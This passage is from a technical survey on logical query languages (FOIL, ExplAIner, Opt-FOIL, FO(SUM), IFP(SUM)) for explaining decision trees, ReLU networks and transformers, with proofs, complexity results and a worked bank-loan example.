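Match(x, y, u, v) := ∀z ((z ⊆ u ∨ z ⊆ v) → (z ⊆ x ↔ z ⊆ y))

Biased(x, u, v) := Full(x) ∧ ∃y (Full(y) ∧ Match(x, y, u, v) ∧ (Pos(x) ↔ ¬Pos(y))).

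Match holds when x and y agree on every unprotected feature. If home ownership is the protected feature, u is (0, –, 0, 0) and v is (1, –, 1, 1). The approval of (1, 1, 0, 0) is then biased, because the model rejects (1, 0, 0, 0). The approval of (1, 1, 1, 1) is unbiased, because the applicant would get the loan even without owning a home. The paper acknowledges that this definition leaves out many other kinds of unfairness.

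For some questions, FOIL can find a smallest answer. One example from the 2023 paper is the smallest set of features whose values determine the model's decision for every applicant. Any such set must include every feature that can reverse some decision by itself, and those features together are enough. There is therefore only one subset-minimal set, and it is also the smallest. For the bank's model, it contains all four features. Finding a smallest answer is difficult only when there are several subset-minimal answers, as there are for (1, 1, 1, 1).

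### Why FOIL cannot define the smallest explanation

The proof in the 2026 paper uses a model whose features form two blocks, left and right. The model accepts an input if every feature in at least one block is 1. A decision tree can compute this by going through the left block in order and switching to the right block at the first 0. With nine features in each block, the tree needs 90 questions.

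When every feature of the input is 1, a sufficient explanation must include all of one block. If it left out a feature from each block, both of those features could be 0 and the model would reject the input. So the only two abductive explanations are the left block and the right block.

The proof compares two models of this kind.

| Model | Features in left block | Features in right block | Is the right block a smallest explanation? |
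|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blocks | m | m | yes, tied with the left block |
| Unequal blocks | m | m + 1 | no, the left block is smaller |

Suppose some FOIL formula defined "y is a smallest explanation of x", and let k be its quantifier rank. We choose blocks long enough for k rounds of the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game, in which Spoiler and Duplicator pick partial inputs from the two models. The game starts with the two all-1s inputs already paired, and likewise the two explanations consisting of the right block. If Duplicator can survive k rounds, the formula has the same truth value in both models, but it should be true in the first and false in the second.

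Duplicator splits each partial input into a left half and a right half. The left blocks have the same length, so Duplicator copies Spoiler's left half exactly. The right blocks differ by one feature, so Duplicator has to choose a right half that hides the difference.

Each pick gives every feature in the right block a 1, a 0 or no value. Features that have received the same values in every pick so far form a group. Duplicator keeps corresponding groups either equal in size or both too large to tell apart in the remaining rounds. A new pick splits a group into at most three parts, so at least one part contains a third of the group or more. Duplicator can therefore copy the small parts exactly and put the extra feature in a large one.

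Blocks of nine and ten are long enough for two rounds, which might go as follows.

| Round | Spoiler, in the right block of ten | Duplicator, in the right block of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | four 1s, three 0s, three gaps | three 1s, three 0s, three gaps |
| 2 | changes the four 1s to two 1s, one 0 and one gap, and keeps the rest | changes the three 1s to one 1, one 0 and one gap, and keeps the rest |

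In both blocks, neither pick is part of the other, and neither is part of the half containing only 1s. So the picks match, even though Spoiler's first pick has one more value than Duplicator's.

We now put the halves back together. One partial input is part of another exactly when this is true of both halves, so Duplicator's replies preserve ⊆. Pos holds of a complete input when one of its halves consists only of 1s. In each half, Duplicator's reply is all 1s exactly when Spoiler's move is, and has gaps exactly when Spoiler's move does, so the replies preserve Pos too. Duplicator survives all k rounds, so the formula cannot exist. The same argument works for every k, which means that no FOIL formula defines the smallest explanation, even if all the models are decision trees.

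### A comparison with monadic second-order logic

The theorem is less surprising if we translate FOIL into monadic second-order logic (MSO) over the features. The 16 parts of (1, 1, 1, 1) correspond to the 16 subsets of the four features. On these parts, ⊆ is ordinary set inclusion, and the parts with a single value stand for individual features.

Logicians treat MSO in the same way. *The Pseudofinite Monadic Second Order Theory of Linear Order* (2021) turns MSO over an ordered set into first-order logic over that set's subsets, with one-member subsets representing its elements. *The Borel monadic theory of order is decidable* (2024) notes that MSO in general reduces to first-order logic with a single sort of object.

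A partial input with both 1s and 0s corresponds to two disjoint sets of features, those with value 1 and those with value 0, so each FOIL quantifier becomes two set quantifiers. FOIL therefore has roughly the power of MSO over the features, with one added predicate on sets, Pos. This is an inference from the two definitions. The papers on FOIL do not state it as a theorem, although the 2026 proof also replaces partial inputs with sets at one point.

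Without Pos, nothing distinguishes one feature from another, so the features form a bare set. MSO cannot compare the sizes of two subsets of a bare set. According to van Benthem and Icard, logicians have known since at least 1954 that set quantifiers add no expressive power to first-order logic when all its predicates are one-place. Formulas in that logic can count only up to a fixed number.

With Pos, the answer depends on the model. If a model accepts an input when more than half of its features are 1, a FOIL formula can use Pos to test whether a set contains more than half of the features. The proof therefore needs a model for which Pos doesn't help in this way, such as the two-block tree.

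FOIL can still express a fixed limit on the number of values in an explanation. An explanation has at most two values if no three different single-value partial inputs are parts of it. A user could ask whether (1, 1, 1, 1) has a sufficient explanation with at most one value, and then with at most two. The first answer is "no" and the second is "yes", so the smallest sufficient explanation has two values. But each limit needs its own formula, and the formulas get longer as the limit rises. The theorem rules out a single formula that works for any number of features.

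### How hard FOIL queries can be

FOIL's other weakness is how much computation it takes to evaluate its formulas. An algorithm can't list all 3^n partial inputs when n is large, so it has to work from the model itself.

The 2021 paper shows that one simple query is NP-hard even on decision trees. The query asks whether a partial input has a completion that the model accepts and would still accept after any change to a single feature. For the bank's model the answer is always "no", because the model would reject any accepted applicant who lost their steady income.

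Arenas and colleagues prove a much stronger result about the polynomial hierarchy, whose levels correspond to longer and longer alternations of "there is" and "for every". For every level there is a fixed FOIL formula that is at least as hard to evaluate on decision trees as any problem in that level. (Each FOIL formula also stays within some level.)

The proof starts from a standard hard problem about a list of clauses. Each clause joins three yes/no variables or their negations with "or", and the variables are divided into groups. The problem is to decide whether there are values for the first group such that, for all values of the second, there are values for the third, and so on, with every clause true.

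To turn the clauses into a decision tree, the proof adds a "selector" feature for each clause. The tree goes through the selectors in order. At the first selector with the value 0, it checks the corresponding clause and accepts if the clause is true. If every selector is 1, it accepts without checking any clause. Checking a clause takes at most three tests, so the tree grows only in proportion to the number of clauses. The tree accepts under every setting of the selectors exactly when all the clauses are true.

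If there is one group of variables, the FOIL query is short and is true when some partial input has values for exactly those variables and satisfies AllPos. For more groups, the formula has a quantifier for each group and one more for the selectors. A single quantifier covers all the values in a group, so the formula stays the same however many variables there are.

People who compute explanations rely on SAT solvers, which work on propositional logic. One call to a solver can answer any question in NP. But some FOIL queries need more than a polynomial number of calls, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a low level, which most complexity theorists doubt.

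The 2021 paper shows that FOIL formulas restricted to only "there is" quantifiers, or only "for every" quantifiers, take polynomial time to evaluate on decision trees. Its prototype answered 60 random queries of this kind on trees with up to 350 features and about 1,000 leaves, taking 0.2 seconds on average and at most 2.5 seconds per query.

But formulas with only "there is" quantifiers cannot define Full. If Full, AllPos and AllNeg are added as basic predicates, some queries become NP-hard on decision trees again. These queries remain easy for perceptrons, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. By this measure, perceptrons are easier to query than decision trees, even though decision trees have a reputation for being easy to interpret.

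### ExplAIner: comparing sizes at a controlled cost

ExplAIner adds a predicate for size to FOIL and restricts how formulas may use quantifiers. The new predicate, y ≼ z, means that y has at most as many values as z, and y ≺ z means that it has fewer. The smallest explanation then has a formula that differs from the one for abductive explanations in a single symbol:

Smallest(x, y) := Sufficient(x, y) ∧ ∀z (z ≺ y → ¬Sufficient(x, z)).

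For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), this formula is false for (1, –, 1, 1) because (1, 1, –, –) is sufficient and has fewer values. It is true for (1, 1, –, –) because no single value is sufficient.

ExplAIner needs both ⊆ and ≼ because neither can be defined from the other. If a formula could define ≼ from ⊆, FOIL could express Smallest, which it can't. Nor can a formula define ⊆ from ≼, which depends only on the number of values. Swapping (–, 0, 0) and (0, 0, –) preserves ≼ but not ⊆, since (–, –, 0) is part of the first and not of the second.

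Adding a predicate to FOIL can only make evaluation harder, so Arenas and colleagues divide the formulas of ExplAIner into three layers.

| Layer | What a formula may contain | Cost of evaluating a fixed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | any first-order formula with ⊆ and ≼, but no reference to the model | polynomial time |
| Quantified | also AllPos and AllNeg, "there is a partial input" and "for every single feature value" | one call to a SAT solver |
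| Full | quantified formulas combined with "and", "or" and "not" | a fixed number of calls |

The complexity results in the last two rows assume that a computer can check AllPos and AllNeg in polynomial time. For a decision tree, it can follow both branches wherever a feature has no value, then look at the leaves it reaches. The assumption also holds for some richer models, such as deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits. If a computer can check only one of the two predicates in polynomial time, the guarantee still covers every formula that doesn't use the other. For neural networks, nobody knows a polynomial-time way to check either.

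Atomic formulas are easy to evaluate even though their quantifiers range over 3^n partial inputs. To compare (1, –, 0, 0) with (1, 1, –, –), we can count the pairs in their columns: 1 and 1 occurs once, – and 1 once, and 0 and – twice. The first is part of the second only if the second has the same value wherever the first has one, and here the second has gaps in two of those columns. The relation ≼ compares how many gaps each partial input has. A quantifier such as "there is a partial input" splits each count into three, according to whether the new partial input has a 1, a 0 or a gap in those columns.

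In this way, every atomic formula becomes a formula about whole numbers and addition. Such formulas belong to Presburger arithmetic, which has a method for removing quantifiers. A computer can therefore count the columns and check a fixed condition on the counts.

This agrees with a result by van Benthem and Icard. Set quantifiers alone add nothing to one-place predicates, but with counting they can express any linear constraint on the sizes of sets. For example, atomic formulas can express that the number of features is even, because this means that some complete input splits into two equal-sized parts with no values in common.

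The full layer permits "not" in front of a quantified formula, so it can also express "for every partial input". But an unrestricted "for every" cannot contain an unrestricted "there is", or the reverse. The formula for Smallest satisfies this rule because its second half means "there is no sufficient explanation with fewer values". To test a proposed explanation, a computer first checks that it is sufficient, then makes one solver call to search for a smaller sufficient one. If the solver finds none, the proposed explanation is a smallest one.

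This check is still hard in the worst case. It is NP-hard to decide whether a decision tree's output has a sufficient explanation with at most k values, where k is part of the question. For k = 5, we can answer that question by putting six new features in front of the tree. If all six are 1, the extended tree gives the output we want to explain; otherwise it continues with the old tree. The six 1s are then a sufficient explanation for the extended tree's output. They are a smallest one exactly when the old tree has no sufficient explanation with five values or fewer, because any five values leave at least one new feature unfixed and so can be sufficient only if they are also sufficient in the old tree.

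Other questions about the approval of (1, 1, 1, 1) also have fixed formulas in ExplAIner.

| Question | Answer for the bank's model |
|---|---|
| Which feature values are in every explanation? | steady income |
| Which feature values are in at least one abductive explanation? | all four |
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | losing the steady income, which gives (0, 1, 1, 1) |
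| What is the largest change that leaves the decision the same? | losing the clean record and the guarantor, which gives (1, 1, 0, 0) |

The formula for the second question has to avoid an alternation of quantifiers, so ExplAIner checks whether some sufficient explanation stops being sufficient when we remove the feature value. Requiring an explanation that contains the value and has no sufficient proper part would put "for every" inside "there is". Any explanation that passes ExplAIner's check can be shrunk to an abductive explanation, which must still contain the value. If it didn't, it would be part of what remained after the removal, and what remained would then be sufficient.

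### Opt-FOIL: finding the explanation

A person refused a loan usually has no explanation to check and wants the computer to find one. Finding an explanation can be much harder than checking one, even for an ExplAIner query. Suppose we ask for values of one group of features such that the model can still accept no matter what values a second group takes. Checking a proposed answer takes one solver call. Finding an answer combines "there is" with "for every", and Arenas and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of calls is not always enough unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

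Opt-FOIL avoids this by allowing only queries of the form

min[φ(x), ρ(y, z)].

Here φ is a quantified formula that describes acceptable answers, and ρ is an atomic formula that puts partial inputs in a strict order. The query returns an acceptable answer that no other acceptable answer precedes in that order. When φ is Sufficient, using ⊂ as the order gives an abductive explanation, and using ≺ gives a smallest one.

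The algorithm has three steps.

1. Ask the solver for any acceptable answer.
2. Ask for another acceptable answer that comes before the current one in the order.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is none, and return the last answer found.

For (1, 1, 1, 1), the solver might first return the whole input and then (1, –, 1, 1). With the order ⊂, the next call finds nothing, so the algorithm returns this three-value explanation. With ≺, the next call finds (1, 1, –, –), and one more call confirms that nothing smaller exists.

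The chain of answers cannot become very long, because no two partial inputs in it can have the same numbers of 1s, 0s and gaps. Suppose an order put one partial input before another with the same numbers. Some rearrangement of the features turns the first into the second. Since ⊆ and ≼ don't depend on which feature is which, the order must also put the second before its own rearranged version, and so on. Repeating the rearrangement enough times restores the first partial input, so it would come before itself, which is impossible in a strict order.

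Every answer in a chain therefore has a different combination of counts. With 21 features there are 253 combinations, so a chain has at most 253 answers, even though there are about 10.5 billion partial inputs. Chains can be longer when the order depends on extra partial inputs, but for a fixed formula their length is still polynomial in the number of features. So Opt-FOIL queries need only a polynomial number of solver calls, on the same classes of model as before.

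The order can also reflect what the user cares about. One order in the paper compares explanations while ignoring a chosen feature, such as gender. Users can also combine conditions. To find one reason for both (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0), they can ask for a partial input that is sufficient for each, and the smallest is (1, 1, –, –). To find another explanation for (1, 1, 1, 1), they can ask for a sufficient one that doesn't contain the first, which gives (1, –, 1, 1).

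### Trials on decision trees

In 2023, Arenas and colleagues tested an earlier version of Opt-FOIL for decision trees. They trained trees with 500 leaves to recognise handwritten digits from images of 784 black or white pixels. Such a tree has about 10^374 partial inputs, too many to check one by one.

The smallest explanation for one image of a 1 suggested that the tree had learned to detect a slanted stripe of white pixels with black around it. Other queries exposed weaknesses: turning a single pixel white changed the classification of an image of a 3, and every pixel in an image of an 8 could be changed without affecting its classification.

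On random data, queries took seconds for trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. The program handled every query in the paper but not every formula in the language. The general method for atomic formulas takes polynomial time, but the constant factor is too large for practical use, so the researchers wrote a separate translation into propositional logic for each predicate they needed.

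All these languages assume yes/no features and two possible outputs. The 2021 prototype handled numeric features by dividing their values into intervals. If a tree tests whether age is at most 16 and whether it is at most 24, and the query mentions age 18, four intervals are enough to answer the query exactly.

Some explanations also require counting the inputs that a model accepts. The 2021 paper gives the example of SHAP scores, a popular measure of how much each feature contributes to a decision. Computing a SHAP score requires going through sets of features and, for each set, counting the accepted inputs that match the applicant on those features. The predicate ≼ does not supply these counts, because it only compares how many values two partial inputs have.

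## Logical queries on a neural network's neurons, weights and inputs

ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL need binary features, but a neural network's inputs are usually real numbers. Such a network has infinitely many possible inputs but only finitely many neurons. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024) compares logics whose variables range over the inputs with logics whose variables range over the neurons.

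Suppose a bank's network takes one number x, an applicant's monthly income in thousands, and approves the loan if its output is above 0. It has two hidden neurons, u and v, and computes

f(x) = −1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output is −1 up to an income of 1, rises steadily to 1 at an income of 3, and then stays there. The bank therefore approves incomes above 2.

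If the domain is the real numbers, we can use first-order logic with addition, multiplication, "less than" and a function symbol f for the network. This formula expresses that a higher income never lowers the score:

∀x ∀y (x ≤ y → f(x) ≤ f(y)).

Another formula finds the smallest change that would give a refused applicant a score of at least 0.5. For an income of 1.5, it is

f(x) ≥ 0.5 ∧ ∀y (f(y) ≥ 0.5 → |x − 1.5| ≤ |y − 1.5|),

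and the only answer is x = 2.5. (The paper's own example has ">" where this one has "≥". With ">", no income would satisfy the formula, because for any income above 2.5 there is a slightly lower one that is closer to 1.5.)

If the domain is the set of neurons, the bank's network has four objects: the input, u, v and the output. The relation E holds between two neurons when an edge leads from the first to the second. The function w gives each edge's weight, and b gives each neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its weighted sum. Formulas can describe the network's construction, for example by comparing two weights, but they have no variables for incomes.

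### Adding up weights: FO(SUM)

A neuron adds up any number of weighted inputs. Plain first-order logic over the neurons cannot express this sum, even if formulas can do arithmetic with individual weights. In a simpler example from Grohe, no first-order formula expresses that the weights entering a neuron have the same sum as the weights leaving it. If every weight is 1, the sums are equal exactly when equally many edges enter and leave, and Duplicator can hide a difference of one edge, as with As and Bs.

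FO(SUM) adds the missing operation. Its formulas can compare numerical terms, and it builds these terms from

- rational constants, biases and weights;
- addition, subtraction, multiplication and division;
- "if φ then s else t", where φ is a formula and s and t are terms;
- sums of the form Σ_{y: φ(y)} t(y), which add up t(y) for every object y that satisfies φ.

FO(SUM) can count objects by adding 1 for each, so it can express "more approved than refused" by comparing two sums. Its variables still range only over the finite domain. Evaluating a fixed formula still takes little computation, because it needs only circuits like those for first-order logic, with extra gates that test whether enough of their inputs are 1.

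To evaluate a network, we define a term for neurons of depth 0, then one for depth at most 1, and so on. The depth of a neuron is the length of the longest path to it from an input. Let val(x) be the number fed into input neuron x. Then

Value₀(x) := if In(x) then val(x) else undefined

Valueₖ₊₁(x) := if In(x) then val(x) else if Out(x) then S(x) else ReLU(S(x)),

where S(x) abbreviates b(x) + Σ_{y: E(y,x)} w(y, x) · Valueₖ(y). Any calculation with an undefined number is undefined, so Valueₖ has a value only for neurons of depth k or less. For an income of 2.5, Value₁ gives 1.5 for u and 0 for v, and Value₂ gives −1 + 1.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the output.

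The same term can show which edges matter for a particular applicant. Let Value′ₖ(x, y, z) be the term Valueₖ(x) with the edge from y to z left out of every sum. For a network of depth k,

Useless(y, z) := E(y, z) ∧ ∀x (Out(x) → Valueₖ(x) = Value′ₖ(x, y, z))

is true of each edge whose removal leaves the output unchanged.

| Income | Output | Useless edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | all four |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | the edge into v and the edge out of v |
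| 5 | 1 | none |

This formula tests one edge at a time, but two edges that are useless individually may matter together. Suppose a hidden neuron has bias 1 and two incoming edges that each contribute −1. Its value is 0. Removing either edge leaves it at 0, but removing both changes it to 1. We can add two more variables to ask about two edges at once, but asking about groups of arbitrary size requires a variable for sets of edges, which is a second-order variable. Researchers who look for "circuits" inside networks ask this kind of question. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes their task as a search for a minimal subgraph, which consists of a set of nodes and a set of edges.

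FO(SUM) is close to the database language SQL, so people can run such queries on ordinary software. Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche (2025), in *SQL4NN*, stored networks as one table of neurons and one of edges. A two-line query found the neurons whose incoming weights were all close to zero, which are candidates for removal. Another query set each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to zero in turn and measured how much the output changed. Running this as a single query was too slow for interactive use on a laptop, so they ran the 784 evaluations separately.

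### Queries that depend only on the function

Different networks can compute the same function, and a query is model-agnostic if its answer is the same for all of them. Every query in first-order logic over the reals is model-agnostic, because its formulas refer to the network only through the function f that it computes. The queries "Which edges are useless?" and "Are there more than a million neurons?" are not model-agnostic.

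The term Valueₖ works only up to depth k, and no other formula can remove this limit. Grohe and colleagues proved that any FO(SUM) sentence that is model-agnostic on networks of every depth is trivial, meaning that it is either true of all networks with the given number of inputs or false of all of them. FO(SUM) therefore cannot express even "f(0) = 0" without a limit on depth.

For the proof, suppose a model-agnostic sentence is true of a network M and false of a network N. We build two larger networks, each with two very long paths from the input to the output. M sits in the middle of one path and N in the middle of the other. The neurons on the paths have bias 0 and their edges have weight 1, so they pass numbers along unchanged. The last edge of one path instead has weight 0, which cuts that path off from the output.

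| | Path that the zero weight cuts off | Function computed |
|---|---|---|
| First network | the path through N | the function of M |
| Second network | the path through M | the function of N |

The sentence should be true of the first network and false of the second. But Hanf's locality theorem extends to FO(SUM), and if the paths are long enough, we can match the neurons of the two networks so that matched neurons have identical surroundings out to the distance the theorem requires. This works because M and N are too far from the output for their surroundings to include the zero weight, and the neurons near the output are too far from M and N for their surroundings to show which path they are on. The theorem then implies that the sentence has the same truth value in both networks, which is a contradiction.

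One detail of the published proof needs repair, because a path of ReLU neurons turns negative numbers into 0 instead of passing them along unchanged. Two parallel paths fix this, one carrying ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x), since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

### Linear pieces in place of real inputs

The proof fails for networks of fixed depth because their paths cannot be arbitrarily long. Grohe and colleagues proved that for any fixed depth and number of inputs, FO(SUM) can express every query that first-order logic over the reals can express without multiplying variables together. FO(SUM) can therefore simulate the quantifier "for every real number", even though its own variables range over a finite set of neurons.

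This is possible because a ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. With one input and one hidden layer, the slope can change only where the weighted sum of some hidden neuron is 0. For a neuron with bias b and input weight w, this happens when the input is −b/w. In the bank's network, u and v have input weight 1 and biases −1 and −3, so the slope changes at incomes of 1 and 3. Neurons can therefore stand for the incomes at which the pieces meet.

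We can find out whether the score ever exceeds 0.9 without testing every income. A linear piece is highest at one of its ends, unless it rises forever, so the formula only has to check the score at each breakpoint and the slopes of the two outermost pieces. Here f(3) = 1, so the score does exceed 0.9. Gerarts and colleagues give the example of a speed controller, where the same method can establish whether the output would ever exceed 70 miles per hour.

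For a query with two real variables, we divide up the plane. To check "a higher income never lowers the score", we draw the lines x = 1, x = 3, y = 1, y = 3 and x = y. They divide the plane into 31 cells: 12 regions, 15 line segments or half-lines, and 4 points. Within a cell, x ≤ y is either true everywhere or false everywhere, and so is f(x) ≤ f(y). So it is enough to check one pair of incomes from each cell, and the bank's network passes.

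We can arrange these cells in stacks above the x-axis.

| Values of x | Cells in the stack above |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 7 |
| exactly 1 | 5 |
| between 1 and 3 | 7 |
| exactly 3 | 5 |
| above 3 | 7 |

"For every y" then means that every cell in a stack satisfies the condition, and "there is a y" means that at least one does. "For every x" ranges over the five stacks. With more variables, the construction stacks cells the same way, one dimension at a time. A fixed-length tuple of neurons can identify each cell, so a quantifier over real numbers becomes a quantifier over tuples of neurons.

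In deeper networks, the formula defines the pieces layer by layer. Each layer needs another block of definitions, so the depth has to be fixed. The number of inputs also has to be fixed, because each extra input adds a dimension and makes the tuples longer. It is an open question whether the theorem also holds for queries that multiply variables together.

### An integral that first-order logic over the reals cannot express

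FO(SUM) can also express some model-agnostic queries that first-order logic over the reals cannot. One example is whether the integral of f from 0 to 1 is zero, meaning that the area above the axis equals the area below it.

For a network with one hidden layer, FO(SUM) computes the integral by adding up the area under each linear piece. A piece from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) has area ½(y₁ + y₂)(x₂ − x₁). For the bank's network between incomes of 0 and 4, the three areas are −1, 0 and 1, so the integral is 0. If neurons share a breakpoint, the formula divides by the number of duplicates. Gerarts and colleagues ran a query of this kind on a network trained to imitate a sine wave, and it returned 0, the correct integral over one period.

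First-order logic over the reals cannot express that a function's integral is zero, because it cannot compare the sizes of two finite sets. Take two disjoint finite sets of points between 0 and 1. Let f be zero except for a narrow upward spike at each point of the first set and a downward spike of the same size at each point of the second. The integral of f is zero exactly when the sets have the same number of points. A formula for "the integral is zero" would therefore give a formula for "the two sets are the same size", and no such formula exists, even with real arithmetic and an uncountable domain.

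Integrals matter for explanation because SHAP scores depend on averages of the model's output over possible inputs. Grohe and colleagues show that FO(SUM) can express SHAP scores for networks of fixed depth if the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed over intervals. With a fixed number of features, the formula can list each set of features that the score depends on.

### Repeating a rule: IFP(SUM)

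Evaluating networks of any depth with one formula requires recursion. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) studies IFP(SUM), which adds a fixed-point operator for numerical functions to FO(SUM). The operator starts with a function that is undefined everywhere. Each round applies a rule to all neurons and fills in values that were still undefined, until a round changes nothing.

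For evaluation, the rule is the definition of Valueₖ₊₁ with the subscripts removed:

Value(x) ← if In(x) then val(x) else if Out(x) then S(x) else ReLU(S(x)).

With an income of 2.5, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Input | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | undefined |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

SQL has a form of recursion that can do this. Gerarts and colleagues found that the recursive query was faster than a fixed sequence of five queries on a network of depth 5.

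First-order logic with fixed-point operators lies between first-order and second-order logic. A second-order definition of the network's output could begin "there is a function F from neurons to numbers that satisfies the network's equation at every neuron", where the variable F ranges over all functions from neurons to numbers. A fixed-point operator builds the one function needed, without quantifying over all of them.

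Unrestricted recursion can produce enormous numbers. Suppose the first neuron on a path has the value 2 and each later neuron has the square of the previous neuron's value. After 30 edges, the value has about 323 million digits. The "scalar" fragment of IFP(SUM) prevents this by forbidding formulas to multiply two recursively defined values or to divide by such a value. Network evaluation stays within the fragment because it multiplies recursive values only by given weights. A computer can evaluate any fixed formula of the scalar fragment in polynomial time.

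The scalar fragment cannot express every model-agnostic query that a computer can answer in polynomial time. For example, it cannot express whether f(1) is an even whole number. Consider a network with one input, n hidden neurons, no biases and a weight of 1 on every edge, so that f(1) = n. The hidden neurons are interchangeable, so recursion cannot process them one after another, and it stops after a number of rounds that does not depend on n. Whether a given formula holds then depends only on some polynomial inequalities in n, which can pick out finitely many intervals but not the even numbers. The full IFP(SUM) cannot express this query either.

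An order on the neurons would help, as it did for evenness in monadic second-order logic (MSO). Grohe and colleagues obtain one by merging neurons that have the same depth, bias and total weight from each earlier merged group. Any two of the resulting neurons differ in depth, bias or incoming weights, so a formula can order them by comparing these in turn. Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi proved that fixed-point logic expresses every polynomial-time property of ordered structures. The scalar fragment can therefore express every polynomial-time model-agnostic query, as long as the merged network's weights are fractions whose numerators and denominators are at most polynomial in its number of neurons. The network with n hidden neurons violates this condition, because merging leaves only three neurons and one edge of weight n.

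### Is the network ever nonzero?

Adding recursion to FO(SUM) does not give it the same power over networks of every depth that it has over networks of a fixed depth. Grohe and colleagues proved that answering ∃x f(x) ≠ 0, one of the simplest queries over the reals, is NP-complete even for networks with one input and one output. Adrian Wurm had already proved NP-completeness for networks with any number of inputs.

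The proof starts from a list of clauses like the one in the proof about FOIL. Deciding whether some assignment of values makes every clause true is a standard NP-complete problem, and the proof turns it into a network. The binary digits of a single real number can represent an assignment. For example, 0.625 is 0.101 in binary, which represents "yes, no, yes". The network has three parts.

1. The first part extracts the digits one after another. For numbers that do not represent an assignment, it may produce values between 0 and 1.
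2. The second part computes the truth of the clauses. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "or" becomes the maximum and "and" becomes the minimum. Call the result t.
3. The last neuron outputs ReLU(2t − 1).

If some assignment makes every clause true, the number that represents it gives t = 1 and an output of 1. If no assignment does, t is never above ½, even when variables take values between 0 and 1. If t were above ½, every clause would contain a variable or negation with a value above ½, and rounding all the variables to 0 or 1 would make every clause true. So the output is zero everywhere exactly when the clauses cannot all be true together.

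A computer can evaluate the scalar fragment in polynomial time, so the fragment cannot express ∃x f(x) ≠ 0 unless P = NP. The network's output is never negative, so the same proof shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether an integral is nonzero.

This also limits a 2024 remark by Grohe and colleagues that a computer can in principle evaluate queries in first-order logic over the reals on ReLU networks in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, the remark holds only for networks of limited depth. Their method starts from a formula without quantifiers that describes the network's function, and for a deep network that formula can be exponentially long. In the network above, the part that extracts the last of n digits has to switch between 0 and 1 almost 2^n times.

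The table compares the logics on networks with one input.

| Query | First-order logic over the reals, any depth | FO(SUM), fixed depth | Scalar IFP(SUM), any depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output for a given input? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is a given edge useless for that input? | no | yes | yes |
| Is f ever nonzero? | yes | yes | no, unless P = NP |
| Is the integral from 0 to 1 zero? | no | yes | no, unless P = NP |
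| Is f(1) an even whole number? | no | no | no |

Grohe and colleagues conjecture that IFP(SUM), even without the scalar restriction, cannot express every linear query over the reals. They describe a stronger logic that can, for networks of any depth. This logic repeats a transformation that can add new objects to the domain, so it can create an object for each linear piece. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to the network's depth. They call it "something of a 'nuclear option'" because, with no limit on the number of rounds, it can express anything that a computer can compute from a network with rational weights.

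## Sequence models: which learned rules first-order logic can state

A model that reads text or other sequences has to handle inputs of any length, so an explanation formula for it must hold at every length too. Suppose a bank's model reads a customer's payment record, with one letter for each month: P for a payment made, M for a missed payment and R for a month in which the bank restructured the loan. The model might approve customers who have made every payment since their last restructuring. With the positions in the record as the domain, this rule has the first-order formula

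∃y (R(y) ∧ ∀z (y < z → P(z))).

No first-order formula expresses "more payments made than missed" or "an even number of missed payments" for records of every length. Whether a model has a first-order explanation therefore depends on which of these rules its design can represent and which it learns in training.

### What attention computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer stores a vector of numbers at each position in the string, starting with a fixed vector for each letter. Each layer updates the vector at every position i in three steps.

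1. It computes a score for each position j from the vectors at i and j.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the vectors using these weights.
3. It combines the average with the vector at i.

After the last layer, the model accepts the string if a weighted sum of the numbers at an end marker is positive. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, describe three ways of turning scores into weights. For four positions with scores 2, 5, 5 and 1, the three methods give the following weights.

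| Type of attention | Weights |
|---|---|
| Unique hard attention: the earliest position with the highest score gets all the weight | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Average hard attention: all positions with the highest score share the weight equally | 0, ½, ½, 0 |
| Softmax attention: each weight is proportional to e^score | 0.02, 0.48, 0.48, 0.01 |

Real transformers use softmax. Researchers study the other two because they are easier to analyse.

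Nothing so far depends on the order of the letters. Masking introduces order by letting each position use only the positions before it. A position encoding does so by adding numbers that depend on each letter's place in the string.

### Why hard attention matches first-order logic

Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved in 2024 that masked transformers with unique hard attention and no position encodings accept exactly the star-free languages, the sets of strings that first-order sentences can define. Every such model therefore has a first-order formula that explains it exactly for strings of every length.

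To turn a first-order formula into a transformer, we first rewrite it in linear temporal logic. Formulas in this logic have no variables, and each is true or false at a given position. An example is "there is an M at some later position". Hans Kamp proved in 1968 that on strings, linear temporal logic can express exactly what first-order logic can. Each part of the formula gets its own number in the vector at each position, which is 1 where that part is true and 0 elsewhere. "Not" becomes 1 − x, and "or" becomes x + ReLU(y − x), the larger of x and y.

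The temporal operators require the attention mechanism. Lin and Barcelo show how to build "φ is true here or at some later position" for transformers with position encodings and no masking. They place position i a fraction 1 − 2^(−i) of the way along a short arc, so the first four positions are at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. Every later position is then closer to the current one than any earlier position is. From position 2, for example, positions 3 and 4 are 0.125 and 0.1875 away, while position 1 is 0.25 away.

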